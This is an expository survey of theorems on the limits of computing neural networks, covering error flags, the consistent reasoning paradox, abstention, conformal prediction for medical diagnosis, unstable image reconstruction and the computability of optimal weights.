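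A perfect flag correctly marks every answer as accurate or inaccurate. This makes it a classifier, so the limits on computing classifiers apply to it too. By Proposition 4.1 of the paper, a program can compute the perfect flag exactly when it can decide, for every input, whether the answer is accurate. A one-sided flag exists exactly when the set it has to confirm is semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm every member in finite time. If the inputs form an interval, only constant classifiers are computable, so a computable perfect flag must mark all answers the same way.

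Corollary 4.3 states that on a connected domain, an estimate with a perfect flag exists only if some program approximates f to within ε everywhere, and that program would make the flag unnecessary. But the corollary does not exclude estimates that are wrong everywhere. For example, if f only takes the values 1 and −1, the constant estimate 5 is always wrong, so a flag that always returns 0 is perfect for it, even if no program can approximate f. The result holds on an interval if the estimate is accurate for at least one computable input.

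A perfect flag can also be impossible to compute when the true function is easy to compute. Suppose f is 0 everywhere between 0 and 1, the estimate is x, and the tolerance is 1/2. The flag would have to return 1 for x below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, which no program can do for every real number. This example contradicts Boche and colleagues' remark that one can always construct a perfect flag for a computable f. However, when f is computable, a program can always confirm the accurate answers by computing the error more and more precisely until it is clearly below the tolerance ε.

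#### The sign function and the arctangent

The paper's example is the sign function, defined here as 1 for zero and positive numbers and −1 for negative numbers. No program can compute it, because it jumps at 0, but a program can compute the smooth estimate (2/π) arctan(x), which rises from −1 to 1. At x = 10 the estimate is 0.937, so the error is 0.063. At x = 1 the estimate is only 0.5.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the estimate is accurate when x is more than about 6.31 away from zero. A one-sided flag can read approximations of x until they show that x lies in this region, then confirm the answer. Using arctan(1000x) instead shrinks the unconfirmed region to numbers within about 0.0063 of zero. No computable estimate can remove that region, because computable functions are continuous and can't stay within 0.1 of the sign as it jumps from −1 to 1.

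The sign of 0 is usually defined as 0, so the arctangent is exactly right at 0. No program can confirm this, because the estimates for numbers right next to 0 are wrong.

If we keep the value 1 at zero, the error of the arctangent is 1 − (2/π) arctan|x|. A program can compute this error for every x, but it can't always decide whether the error is below exactly 0.1. It can instead compute a flag that approves errors below 0.1, warns about errors above 0.11, and may do either in between. This flag works on every input, including 0, where it correctly warns.

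#### Flags that warn too often

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel have asked whether a machine could recognise that it can't solve a task and ask a person for help. In their 2024 preprint, Boche and colleagues concluded that digital hardware can't do this, because for a non-computable problem no algorithm recognises every failure. The journal version states more cautiously that nobody can guarantee that a self-driving car will ask for help in the cases where computability limits its performance.

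Even the weaker statement assumes that the car must not ask for help unnecessarily, since a car that always asked would never miss a failure. There is often a good compromise. For example, the cautious program for the threshold 1/2 can ask for help if it has no answer after 20 approximations, which happens on less than four millionths of the interval.

For some problems, no such compromise exists. In the earlier example with small intervals around all the fractions, no program can confirm that an input lies outside the intervals. A program that never gives a wrong answer therefore has to signal for help on at least two thirds of the domain. Medical classes probably have simpler boundaries, but a flag is useful only if they do.

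### The consistent reasoning paradox

In 2024, Alexander Bastounis, Anders Hansen and co-authors published a related theorem, which they call the consistent reasoning paradox, about AI that answers questions in words. They say an AI reasons consistently if, whenever it answers one wording of a problem correctly, it also answers every equivalent wording correctly. For example, "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?" are equivalent. Their proofs use arithmetic problems in which the same number can be written in different ways.

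For example, the AI may have to say whether a number is at least 1/2. A question can state the number as 0.46875, or it can describe the number as xₙ, from the proof about the threshold classifier, and include program n. The value of xₙ is 1/2 − 2⁻ᵗ if program n stops after t steps and 1/2 if it never stops, so the two questions are about the same number if program n stops after five steps.

The paradox is that an AI can answer every problem in a collection correctly if it receives them in only one wording, with the numbers written plainly, but an AI that always answers and tries to handle every wording must sometimes be wrong. Answering every wording correctly would require solving the halting problem, which no program can do. The AI must also be wrong infinitely often, because someone could fix a finite number of errors by adding a table of corrections.

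Letting the program toss coins doesn't help. Suppose a randomised program answered every question correctly with probability above 1/2. A second, deterministic program could go through the possible sequences of coin tosses, add up the probability of each answer, and stop when one total exceeded 1/2. That answer would have to be right, so the second program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Hansen (2026) describes this as an AI that is "pretty sure" rewriting itself to become completely certain.

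In the theorem, "sure" has a narrow meaning. The probability comes from the program's own coin tosses, and it must exceed 1/2 for every question. The theorem doesn't rule out the kind of confidence a dermatologist has when she is 80 percent sure that a mole is benign, meaning that about 80 of 100 similar moles would be.

The theorem also shows that an AI can be right without being able to explain why. In the illustration, some programs never stop, but this can't be proved in a given system of axioms. An AI that answers "yes, at least 1/2" is then right but can't justify its answer within that system.

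#### The "I don't know" function

An AI can avoid errors if it is allowed to decline to answer. In the illustration, it can run program n for M steps. If the program stops, the AI correctly answers that the number is below 1/2, and otherwise it outputs "I don't know". A larger M lets it answer more questions, but never all of them. It could also answer "yes" in some cases by searching for proofs that the program never stops.

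Bastounis and co-authors prove that any AI that reasons consistently and never answers incorrectly must implicitly compute a function of this kind, which they call the "I don't know" function. The function needs a limit on effort, like M, at which the AI gives up. In mathematics, a proof checker already works as a one-sided flag, since it accepts only valid proofs and cannot confirm a true statement submitted without one.

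#### From arithmetic to human-like intelligence

Bastounis and co-authors apply the theorem to artificial general intelligence by assuming that it would pass the Turing test, in which a machine imitates a person in conversation. They also assume that a machine that passes would reason consistently. This second assumption is doubtful, because people recognise two requests for the time as equivalent but generally can't tell whether two long programs describe the same number. A machine as consistent as a person would only have to handle wordings that people can handle. If we limit the length of the questions, there are finitely many of them, so a table of correct answers exists in principle.

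Hansen goes further and claims that no modern chatbot has the required mechanism, now called the "indeterminacy function", and that superintelligence cannot be achieved without it. The second claim follows if a superintelligence must, by definition, answer questions in an infinite family of wordings without error. But a system could outperform every human doctor and mathematician without meeting that definition.

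In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) uses the paradox to argue that language models should abstain more often, but doesn't apply the theorem to them because current models don't reason consistently in the sense it requires. Results from Kelly and colleagues support this caution, since even the best models they tested were less reliable across close variants of an easy question than on single tries. Ravikumar also notes that practical methods, such as refusing to answer below a certain confidence, don't compute the function in the theorem.

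Being wrong infinitely often may also be harmless. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in reply to computability theorems in general. An AI that erred only on questions more than a million words long could be wrong infinitely often without anyone noticing. The paper also observes that an unanswerable question can have an acceptable answer. For example, an AI asked whether the continuum hypothesis is true can correctly reply that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) similarly argues that "I don't know" should not automatically count as wrong, and that an AI can avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by saying it.

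#### The price of never being wrong

Refusing to answer has a cost. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that an AI system can't have all three of these properties:

- It is accurate, meaning that it may abstain but never answers incorrectly.
- People trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
- It has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

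The proof builds a program G around the system. G receives another program P and a record of the system's computation on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict "P always stops", G runs P on the same input (P and the record) and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops at once. If the system is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that always stop. But the system can never reach that verdict about G, because we could then give G its own code and the record of the verdict, and G would have to return something different from its own output.

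People who trust the system can therefore prove that G always stops, while the system must abstain. Their proof depends on that trust, so they may be wrong if the system is inaccurate. Panigrahy and Sharan add that looser definitions of the three properties could be compatible and still useful. The theorem shows that a trusted system that never errs must leave some solvable problems unanswered, but the problem constructed to prove this has little to do with medicine.

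*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) is more encouraging about learning to detect errors. In its model, the set of correct statements is one of a known list of possible sets, and a detector must determine whether an AI ever produces statements outside the correct set. With labelled examples of both correct and incorrect statements, this is always possible "in the limit", meaning that the detector's verdict is right from some point on, but the user cannot tell when that point has come. Some methods can offer weaker guarantees that hold after a fixed number of examples.

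### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a classifier answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise refers the case to a person. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage, and if the confidence scores are informative, it also lowers the error rate among the answers. These invented figures for 1,000 patients show a typical trade:

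| Minimum confidence | Patients answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 850 | 17 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |

At a threshold of 80 percent, the network refers 150 patients to a doctor. It would have misclassified 33 of them and classified the other 117 correctly. The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with an unnecessary referral. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad, the network should answer only when its probability of being wrong is below 1 in 20.

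A hospital can also bound the remaining errors. If it fixes the 95 percent threshold in advance and then finds 3 errors in a new random sample of 600 answers, it can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate among answers is below about 1.3 percent.

Distribution shift can make confidence scores misleading. Suppose the toy network for moles abstains whenever its score is within 0.15 of zero. With the camera that records moles 0.1 paler, the first patient's score is −0.1 and the network abstains, as it should. If the camera recorded the mole 0.2 paler, the score would be −0.3. The network would then wrongly send the patient home, with a score further from zero than the 0.2 it gave when it was right.

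Training can also discourage abstention. Ravikumar notes that four of the best-known language-model benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. On a question with four options, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who select models by these scores favour models that guess. Ravikumar cites a test on 20 data sets in which additional training in reasoning made models 24 percent worse at abstaining on average, and proposes scoring correct, wrong and withheld answers separately.

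### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the true class. It works with any trained classifier. A clinic using it first needs calibration cases, which are patients with known diagnoses whose data was not used for training. For each case, the clinic computes a score that is high when the network did badly, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true class.

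Suppose the clinic has n calibration cases and accepts an error rate of α. It sorts their scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10 percent, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th score. For a new patient, the set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

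If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set contains every class that the network gives a probability of at least 0.3. For a patient with probabilities of 0.90 for a benign mole, 0.08 for melanoma and 0.02 for another cancer, the set is {benign}. For a patient with probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the set is {benign, melanoma}, which a doctor can treat as a warning.

The proof assumes that the 99 calibration patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent random draws from one population are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new patient's true score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The set contains the true class exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90 percent. Ties can only raise this probability. The proof doesn't assume that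 the network is accurate, but an inaccurate network produces large sets.

The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration samples as well as patients. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage of one clinic's threshold has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. (In conformal prediction, coverage means the share of sets that contain the true class.)

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to patients who get a single answer. Suppose there are two classes, and 50 of 100 patients get a set containing both, which is always right. If the single answers are right for 40 of the other 50 patients, the overall coverage is 90 percent, but only 80 percent of the single answers are right.

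#### Groups and individual patients

Overall coverage can hide poor coverage within a group. Suppose the sets contain the true class for 95 percent of patients in one group and 45 percent in another, and the second group makes up a tenth of all patients. Overall coverage is then 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 percent. Coverage would drop to 70 percent at a specialist clinic that used the same threshold but drew half its patients from the second group. This wouldn't violate the guarantee, which applies only when new patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases.

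A clinic that knows which group is at risk can calibrate separately for it. This takes at least nine cases from the group for a 90 percent guarantee, and many more for a stable threshold. If the clinic knows how the mix of patients has changed, it can also weight the calibration cases differently. Weighting doesn't correct for a new camera that makes moles look paler, because the same recorded darkness then comes from a darker mole.

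Ideally, coverage would be 90 percent for every individual input. Vladimir Vovk, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the population. Suppose a method guarantees it for every possible population, and the inputs are continuous, so that no exact input has a positive probability. Then for almost every input, each class must be in the set with a probability of at least 90 percent, however implausible that class is. With two classes, the sets must contain at least 1.8 classes on average. A method that ignores the input, and returns both classes 90 percent of the time and an empty set otherwise, achieves the same coverage with sets of that average size.

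A patient whose mole is obviously benign shows why. There is a range of inputs around hers so narrow that the calibration data almost certainly contain nobody from it. A second population could be identical except that everyone in this range has melanoma. The calibration data would almost certainly look the same in both, so the method can't distinguish the populations. For patients in this range, it must include melanoma 90 percent of the time in the second population, and so it must do so almost exactly as often in the first.

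The imagined second population is medically absurd. If we assume the probability of disease changes smoothly with the image, the proof fails, and a method could learn about one patient from other patients with similar images. The guarantee would then depend on an assumption that calibration data can't fully verify.

### Results from medical images

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, tested a form of selective prediction in which a system learns from past cases when to accept a network's answer and when to leave the decision to clinicians. Compared with the usual British practice of having two readers check each mammogram, it reduced false alarms by 25 percent and clinicians' workload by 66 percent without missing more cancers. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced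 false alarms by 5 to 15 percent for three of five commercial networks. These tests were simulations on past cases, so they don't show how clinicians would handle the cases left to them.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested conformal sets on prostate biopsies, including samples unlike the training data. On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanner as the training data, the network alone made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With conformal prediction it made one, but flagged 175 (22 percent) as unreliable. A pathologist would have had to check about 13 flagged biopsies for each error avoided.

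On unusual types of prostate tissue, the system flagged 143 biopsies (80 percent), and errors fell from 44 (25 percent) to 3 (2 percent). Flagging therefore caught most of the additional errors, although the exchangeability premise no longer held. But if the three remaining errors were among the roughly 36 unflagged biopsies, about 8 percent of the unflagged answers were wrong, compared with 0.2 percent on familiar tissue. The same team also used conformal prediction to test for a shift before relying on the network. Between 10 and 49 biopsies from other scanners and laboratories were enough to detect systematic differences that made the network's predictions worse.

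## Why a good network can exist that no training algorithm finds

Referring doubtful cases to a doctor limits the harm from a network's errors, but preventing the errors would be better. A classical theorem guarantees that an accurate network exists for many tasks, though more recent theorems show that no training algorithm can find it in every case.

### Existence without a method

The guarantee comes from the universal approximation theorem, by which networks can approximate continuous functions as closely as one likes. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) uses a version that holds for every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial. Polynomials are excluded because they limit what a network can produce. If the activation is t², for example, a network with one hidden layer can only produce polynomials of degree 2 or less, however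 many neurons it has. The ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem applies to it.

If we know the target function, we can sometimes build the network by hand. For a function of one variable, we can calculate its value at many points and join them with straight lines, using one ReLU neuron per corner. A training algorithm gets only a finite number of examples, stored as rounded numbers, and must compute the network's weights in finite time.

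Sometimes knowing that a solution exists is enough to find it. If an equation has a solution in whole numbers, a computer can find it by trying combinations one after another, because it can check each one exactly. When the data are real numbers available only as approximations, the computer can't always determine whether a candidate is correct.

Boche and colleagues call it a Type 2 failure when a computable solution exists but no algorithm can find it from data in every case. Each learning algorithm then has some problem that it gets wrong whatever data set it receives. A Type 1 failure, such as that of the threshold classifier, is more basic because no computable solution exists.

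Several of these papers present their results as contributions to Smale's 18th problem. According to *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019), this is the last problem on the mathematician Steve Smale's list for the 21st century: "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" No single theorem can settle a question that broad, but Smale also wanted models of computation that work with approximate inputs, and the theorems below use such models.

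### Reconstructing an image from too few measurements

An MRI scanner measures y = Ax + e, where x is an image with N pixels, A is a matrix with m rows that describes the scanner, and e is noise. In a fast scan m is smaller than N, so many images fit the data. Compressed sensing chooses among them by minimising the sum of absolute values |x₁| + … + |x_N|, which favours images with few non-zero entries. The three standard versions of this problem differ in how they allow for noise.

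In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022), Colbrook, Antun and Hansen asked whether an algorithm can train a network to solve these problems. Colbrook explains in a set of lecture slides, *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, that the team chose them to avoid "bizarre, unnatural & pathological mappings". For any finite set of measurements, there exists a network that returns a correct minimiser for each one, because a large enough network can fit any finite number of points. The difficulty is in computing those minimisers.

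#### An example with two pixels

Suppose a scanner takes a single measurement of two pixels, y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where the sensitivities a₁ and a₂ are both close to 1, and the result is y = 1. We ignore noise and look for the image with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂| that fits the measurement exactly. If a₁ is slightly larger than a₂, the best image puts all the brightness in the first pixel and is close to (1, 0). If a₂ is slightly larger, the best image is close to (0, 1). If they are equal, every way of dividing the brightness between the pixels is equally good.

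Now suppose the computer receives a₁ and a₂ only as approximations, and all of them so far are exactly 1. It must answer at some point, because the sensitivities may really be equal. Say it answers after 30 approximations, which are accurate to within 2⁻³⁰. The true sensitivities could still differ by 2⁻³¹ in either direction, so the right image could be near (1, 0) or near (0, 1). These are 1.41 apart, so any answer is off by at least about 0.7 in one of the two cases.

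Including solved examples in the training data doesn't help, because the measurements and matrices are approximate and each solution belongs to the approximate problem, not the true one. For example, when both sensitivities are rounded to 1, the image (1, 0) is a valid solution in the training data even if the right answer to the true problem is (0, 1).

Choosing between the two images by coin toss is correct half the time, and the theorem shows that no randomised algorithm can guarantee a higher success rate.

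#### K digits, K − 1 digits and K − 2 digits

Colbrook and colleagues proved that for every whole number K above 2, there is an infinite class of reconstruction problems with these properties:

- No algorithm can always produce a network that is accurate to K digits, meaning that its error is at most 10⁻ᴷ. A randomised algorithm can't guarantee this with any probability above 1/2.
- Some algorithm always achieves K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough.
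- Some algorithm always achieves K − 2 digits from a fixed amount of data, which can be as little as one item.

Two copies of the two-pixel example give the same pattern. In the first copy, the sensitivities may be equal and the measurement is 3 × 10⁻ᴷ instead of 1, so the two candidate images are about 4.2 × 10⁻ᴷ apart. An algorithm can't choose between them reliably, so K digits are impossible, but the image halfway between them is accurate enough for K − 1 digits. In the second copy, the measurement is ten times as large and the sensitivities are never equal. To get K − 1 digits, the algorithm must find out which sensitivity is larger. It always can if it reads enough approximations, but the difference can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of approximations is always enough. For K − 2 digits, the halfway image is accurate enough in both copies, and the algorithm can give it almost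 immediately.

"More data" here means more accurate versions of the same finite set of examples. A hospital could not get around the theorem by scanning more patients, but the theorem does not imply that it needs to.

The amount of data can matter a great deal in the worst case. For any limit on the data, there is a problem where a randomised algorithm that stays within the limit has a probability close to (N − m)/(N + 1 − m) or higher of failing to reach K − 1 correct digits, where N is the number of pixels and m is the number of measurements. This value is 1/2 with 20 pixels and 19 measurements, and 0.99997 with 50,000 pixels and 12,500 measurements.

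Colbrook and colleagues describe their problems as well-conditioned, with the relevant condition numbers at most 1. A condition number measures how much a problem magnifies errors in its data, but the standard condition numbers don't rule out a jump in the minimiser. In the two-pixel example, AAᵀ is a single number, so its condition number is exactly 1, and the best image still jumps.

#### The numerical test

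The team also trained networks on three such classes, with K = 1, 3 and 6. Each image had 20 entries, six of them non-zero, and the scanner took 19 measurements. There were 8,000 training examples. One kind of network was LISTA, which learns to imitate the steps of a standard reconstruction algorithm. The other was the team's own design, called FIRENET. The table shows their errors when the inputs were accurate to within 2⁻³⁰:

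| K | Error allowed for K digits | LISTA's error | FIRENET's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3000000 | 0.2598052 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0030000 | 0.0025980 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

In every class, both networks were accurate to K − 1 digits but not to K, as the theorem predicts. The errors were almost the same when the inputs were accurate only to within 2⁻¹⁰, so more accurate inputs didn't help. The impossibility result depends on the proof, because testing two kinds of network can't show that every algorithm fails.

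LISTA's error is three times the allowed error in every row, which suggests that the three classes are much the same problem at different scales. The scale also determines whether the missing digit matters. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, no radiologist would notice an error of three millionths, but an error of 0.3 could hide a lesion.

#### Breakdown epsilon

The breakdown epsilon of a problem class is the error that no algorithm can get below on every input. In the two-pixel example it is about 0.7. Colbrook and colleagues add that when the breakdown epsilon is above zero, it is typically impossible to check whether an algorithm has failed on a given input. A method that is right half the time would then be hard to use, because nobody could tell which of its answers were right.

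*Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) gives explicit bounds for two of the three versions. If the tolerance for noise is below 1/4, no computable function can approximate the reconstruction to within 1/4 for every matrix and measurement of a given size. For the version that penalises misfit, the bound is 1/8. These are large errors, since the measurements in the theorem have a length of at most 1. The result holds even for Banach–Mazur computability, the weakest of the usual notions, and even if all inputs are computable numbers. But it only rules out a single algorithm that handles all matrices of a given size. An algorithm designed for one hospital scanner with a few sampling patterns might still succeed.

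#### Why looking up the halting problem doesn't help

The barrier in Colbrook's theorem remains even for a machine that can solve the halting problem. Such a machine can compute the threshold classifier only by examining the program that produces the approximations, and in Colbrook's setting the algorithm receives the approximations without a program. The algorithm has to stop after reading finitely many of them, and extra computing power can't supply the later digits, which may decide the answer.

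The obstacle is therefore the inexact input, and it has little to do with neural networks. Any other method for computing the same minimisers from the same data would fail as well. (Machines that receive real numbers exactly are a different matter.)

### FIRENETs

Colbrook and colleagues also found a condition under which an algorithm can compute an accurate and stable network. Roughly, the scanner must not be nearly blind to any detail that consists of only a few coefficients. They call this the robust null space property. It implies that for some constant C, any two sparse images x and x′ satisfy

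‖x − x′‖ ≤ C‖A(x − x′)‖

Sparse images that look different must therefore produce different measurements. The two-pixel scanner violates this when both sensitivities are 1, because the sparse images (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same measurement.

Most wavelet coefficients of a real image are close to zero, although the image is not sparse pixel by pixel. The team proved that an MRI scanner that samples frequencies at random, according to a suitable plan, satisfies the condition with high probability. The number of measurements it needs is roughly the number of important wavelet coefficients times a factor that grows only logarithmically.

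When the condition holds, an algorithm can construct a FIRENET (fast iterative restarted network) whose error is at most a constant times δ + e⁻ⁿ, where δ accounts for the noise and the part of the image that is not sparse. The number of layers is proportional to n, so each tenfold reduction in e⁻ⁿ takes the same number of additional layers.

FIRENETs have the form of neural networks, but the algorithm computes their weights from the scanner's matrix and the expected sparsity, without the usual training on a collection of images. In effect, the layers carry out the steps of a compressed sensing method, and the stability guarantee comes from compressed sensing.

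The team compared a FIRENET with AUTOMAP, an MRI network whose developers had promised "superior immunity to noise". A search for small worst-case changes to the measurements found some that completely deformed AUTOMAP's image. The same kind of search was tuned much more heavily for the FIRENET and used changes at least as large, but the errors in the FIRENET's image were no larger in order of magnitude than the changes. Feeding AUTOMAP's deformed image into a 25-layer FIRENET also repaired the image.

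Stability alone is easy to achieve, but a stable network can miss details in an image. The team trained a U-net, a common type of image network, on pictures of ellipses. It was accurate but unstable when the training data had no noise. Adding noise to the data made it stable, but it then erased a short text that the team had put in a test image. The FIRENET was stable and kept the text. However, its guarantee covers only images that are nearly sparse in wavelets, and the error it allows could be large enough to hide a faint lesion.

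### Classifiers of a fixed size

Bastounis and colleagues proved a theorem about classifiers with a different premise. It assumes that the developer fixes the network's architecture before training. They construct classification problems for which all of the following hold with high probability:

- Some network of the chosen size classifies every training and test example correctly.
- Every network of that size, including the successful one, gives wrong answers near some of those examples. A single tiny change, affecting at most two input features, is enough for all of them.
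- A network of another size is correct on all the examples and in a small region around each.

Training can't fix this, because the instability affects every network of the chosen size. Adversarial training, which adds worst-case changes to the examples, could make such a network more stable only by making it less accurate.

#### The striped problem

In every problem in the proof, the true class depends only on the first feature, x₁, which lies between 0 and 1. The class is 1 if a/x₁, rounded up, is odd, and 0 otherwise, where a is a constant between 1/2 and 1. The two classes therefore alternate in stripes that get narrower as x₁ approaches zero.

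With a = 1, we can take examples with x₁ = 0.667, 0.4, 0.286 and 0.222, whose classes are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The construction adds a clue in the second feature, which is 0 for class 0 and a tiny number, say 0.001, for class 1. A network can then ignore the stripes and get every example right by returning 1,000 times the second feature. But if we change (0.4, 0.001) to (0.4, 0), the output drops from 1 to 0 although the true class is still 1.

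The second feature is a shortcut. A stable network would have to follow the stripes instead, which takes more neurons as the number of stripes grows. Along a straight line, the output of a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons has at most 101 straight pieces, too few to follow several hundred alternating classes. The stable network must therefore have a different size.

#### How much data the theorem needs

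Suppose there are r training examples and s test examples, and the hidden layers have N₁, N₂ and so on up to N_{L−1} neurons. The theorem guarantees at least q unstable examples with a probability above 1 − p if

r + s ≥ C · max{p⁻³, q^(3/2) · [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) … (N_{L−1} + 1)]^(3/2)}

for some constant C. To get a sense of the scale, suppose C is 1. One hidden layer of 100 neurons then requires about 1,000 examples before the theorem guarantees even one unstable example. Two such layers require about a million and three about a billion. Modern classifiers have far more layers and neurons, so unless C is extremely small, no existing data set comes close to what the theorem needs for them.

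Bastounis and colleagues conclude from the inequality that more data can make the problem worse. As the dataset grows, the guaranteed number of unstable examples rises, but the guaranteed share falls. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons and C = 1, the theorem guarantees 99 unstable examples in a million (0.01 percent) and about 9,900 in a billion (0.001 percent). The true share could be much higher, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

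The stable network's guarantee is also limited, because it ensures correct outputs only within a distance of (C · n)⁻⁴ of each example, where n is the larger of r and s, divided by p. With 1,000 training examples, at most 1,000 test examples, p = 0.1 and C = 1, that distance is 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic.

The theorem covers uncountably many such classification functions, each with uncountably many suitable distributions of examples, but this doesn't mean that such functions are common. Those in the proof are all the same striped pattern, stretched by a different factor a. The classical "no free lunch" theorem finds a separate bad problem for each learning algorithm. This theorem goes further in one respect, because every network of a given size fails on the same problem.

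The paper's other main theorem is closer to Colbrook's. It shows that a network with the smallest possible loss can exist even though no randomised algorithm can reliably compute its outputs, including on the training examples. The striped problem suggests why. A network of the chosen size can fit the data perfectly if the second feature is 0.000…001 for class 1, but not if it is exactly 0. An algorithm that reads only approximations may be unable to tell which is the case.

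### The best loss and the best weights

We can know the lowest loss without knowing which weights achieve it, as the two-pixel example shows. The smallest possible total brightness is 1 divided by the larger sensitivity, and a computer can approximate this number to any accuracy. But it can't always approximate the image that has this total. If the sensitivities differ by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an even split between the pixels has almost exactly the smallest total but is still about 0.7 away from the best image.

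*Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) proves a general theorem of this kind. It applies when the problem can vary continuously from one region to another, and the best solutions in the two regions stay at least a fixed distance κ apart. Under some further conditions, no computable function can get closer than κ/2 to a best solution for every input.

Some algorithms that improve their answer step by step provably converge to a best solution on every input. But if the theorem applies, no computable rule can determine when the answer is within a given small distance of that solution, so a loss that has stopped falling doesn't show that the weights are close to the best ones.

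Lee and colleagues apply this to a tiny network that adds up the outputs of three ReLU neurons. It has three inputs, nine adjustable weights and no biases. For data sets of 14 or more examples, no algorithm can always find weights that minimise the loss, or even weights at a distance of less than 4 from them. They expect the same for larger networks but don't prove it.

They also acknowledge that the theorem is about weights, while users mostly care about the function the network computes. Very different weights can give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in this network changes the weights but not the output. Boche and colleagues later cite the result as showing that no algorithm can reach a nearly optimal loss on every data set, a stronger claim than the theorem proves.

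Lee and colleagues take the result as a warning about methods that use a trained network's weights directly, including some attribution methods. That seems too pessimistic for explanations, because an explanation has to describe the network's actual weights, whether or not they are the best possible.

### Recovering a network from its own outputs

Boche and colleagues consider a task that should be easier. The data come from a network of known architecture, so a perfect solution exists. An algorithm gets n input-output examples from this network and has to recover the network's weights, or any other weights that compute the same function.

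Their Theorem 3.7 shows that no algorithm can do this for every network. For each algorithm, each n and each distance ε, there is a network whose weights the algorithm misses by more than ε, even with the best choice of n inputs. The theorem requires that the first layer have at least three neurons and that the inputs come from a bounded region. It also requires an activation function, such as the ReLU, that is computable, has a limited slope and is not a straight line.

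#### A spike that is too steep

Narrow spikes show how this can happen. Three ReLU neurons can form a spike 1/30,000 high with a slope of 30,000. If no weight in such a network is larger than W, its slope is at most 3W², so a slope of 30,000 requires at least one weight of 100 or more. Lower, steeper spikes need even larger weights, although their outputs are closer to zero.

A training algorithm turns n examples into weights. The examples from all these spikes lie in a bounded region, because the inputs are bounded and the outputs are close to zero. If the algorithm computes a continuous function of the data, the weights it produces from examples in that region can't exceed some maximum. A steep enough spike needs weights far above that maximum, so the algorithm can't produce them.

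This argument works for algorithms that accept all real numbers as inputs. Boche and colleagues state the theorem more broadly, for algorithms that only have to handle computable numbers, but their proof has a gap. It assumes that a single threshold for "small enough" works for all data, so that any change in the data below it has a small effect on the weights. That doesn't follow from continuity. Squaring is continuous, but adding 0.001 to the input changes the square of 1 by about 0.002 and the square of 1,000 by about 2. The argument about spikes doesn't fix this, because an algorithm that only has to handle computable numbers can compute a function that is unbounded even on a bounded interval.

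The failure may also be harmless. An algorithm that returned the zero function instead of the spike would be wrong by at most 1/30,000 on any input. The network's weights would be far from the correct ones, but few users would notice the difference in its answers.

#### Approximate recovery

If a small error is acceptable, an algorithm can succeed on the training data. Theorem 4.5 of the same paper shows that for any ε above zero, some algorithm always finds a network whose outputs are within ε of the correct ones on every training example. The algorithm tests all networks of the right architecture with fractions as weights, one by one, until it reaches one that is close enough, and such a network always exists. The method that works for equations in whole numbers also works here because a computer can check an approximate match.

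The algorithm is useless in practice because even a network with nine weights and biases has about 5 × 10²⁹ candidates if each weight or bias can take 2,001 values. Boche and colleagues also point out that a table of the training examples would be just as accurate on those examples, without any network.

Their Theorem 4.6 extends the guarantee to new inputs close to the training examples, provided that the original network's weights stay below a known limit. This limit rules out very steep spikes in the network's output. Suppose neither network has a slope above 10 and they differ by less than 0.01 at a training example. At a distance of 0.001 from that example, they can differ by at most 0.03. If the examples form a fine enough grid, the guarantee covers every possible input. But a grid with ten values for each of 30 laboratory measurements would need 10³⁰ patients.

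The guarantee also assumes that the data come exactly from a network of the given architecture. Real diagnoses do not come from such a network, and Boche and colleagues leave open which weaker requirements would avoid Type 2 failure for such data.

### Do the hard cases occur in practice?

In all these theorems, an algorithm fails on some input that the proof constructs for that purpose, and real data may never look like such inputs. Linear programming is a good reason to take this objection seriously. It finds the best solution under linear constraints, and companies routinely use it for planning. Lee and colleagues prove that with real-valued coefficients, no algorithm can always approximate the best solution to within less than 1/2, yet people have solved linear programs successfully since the 1940s.

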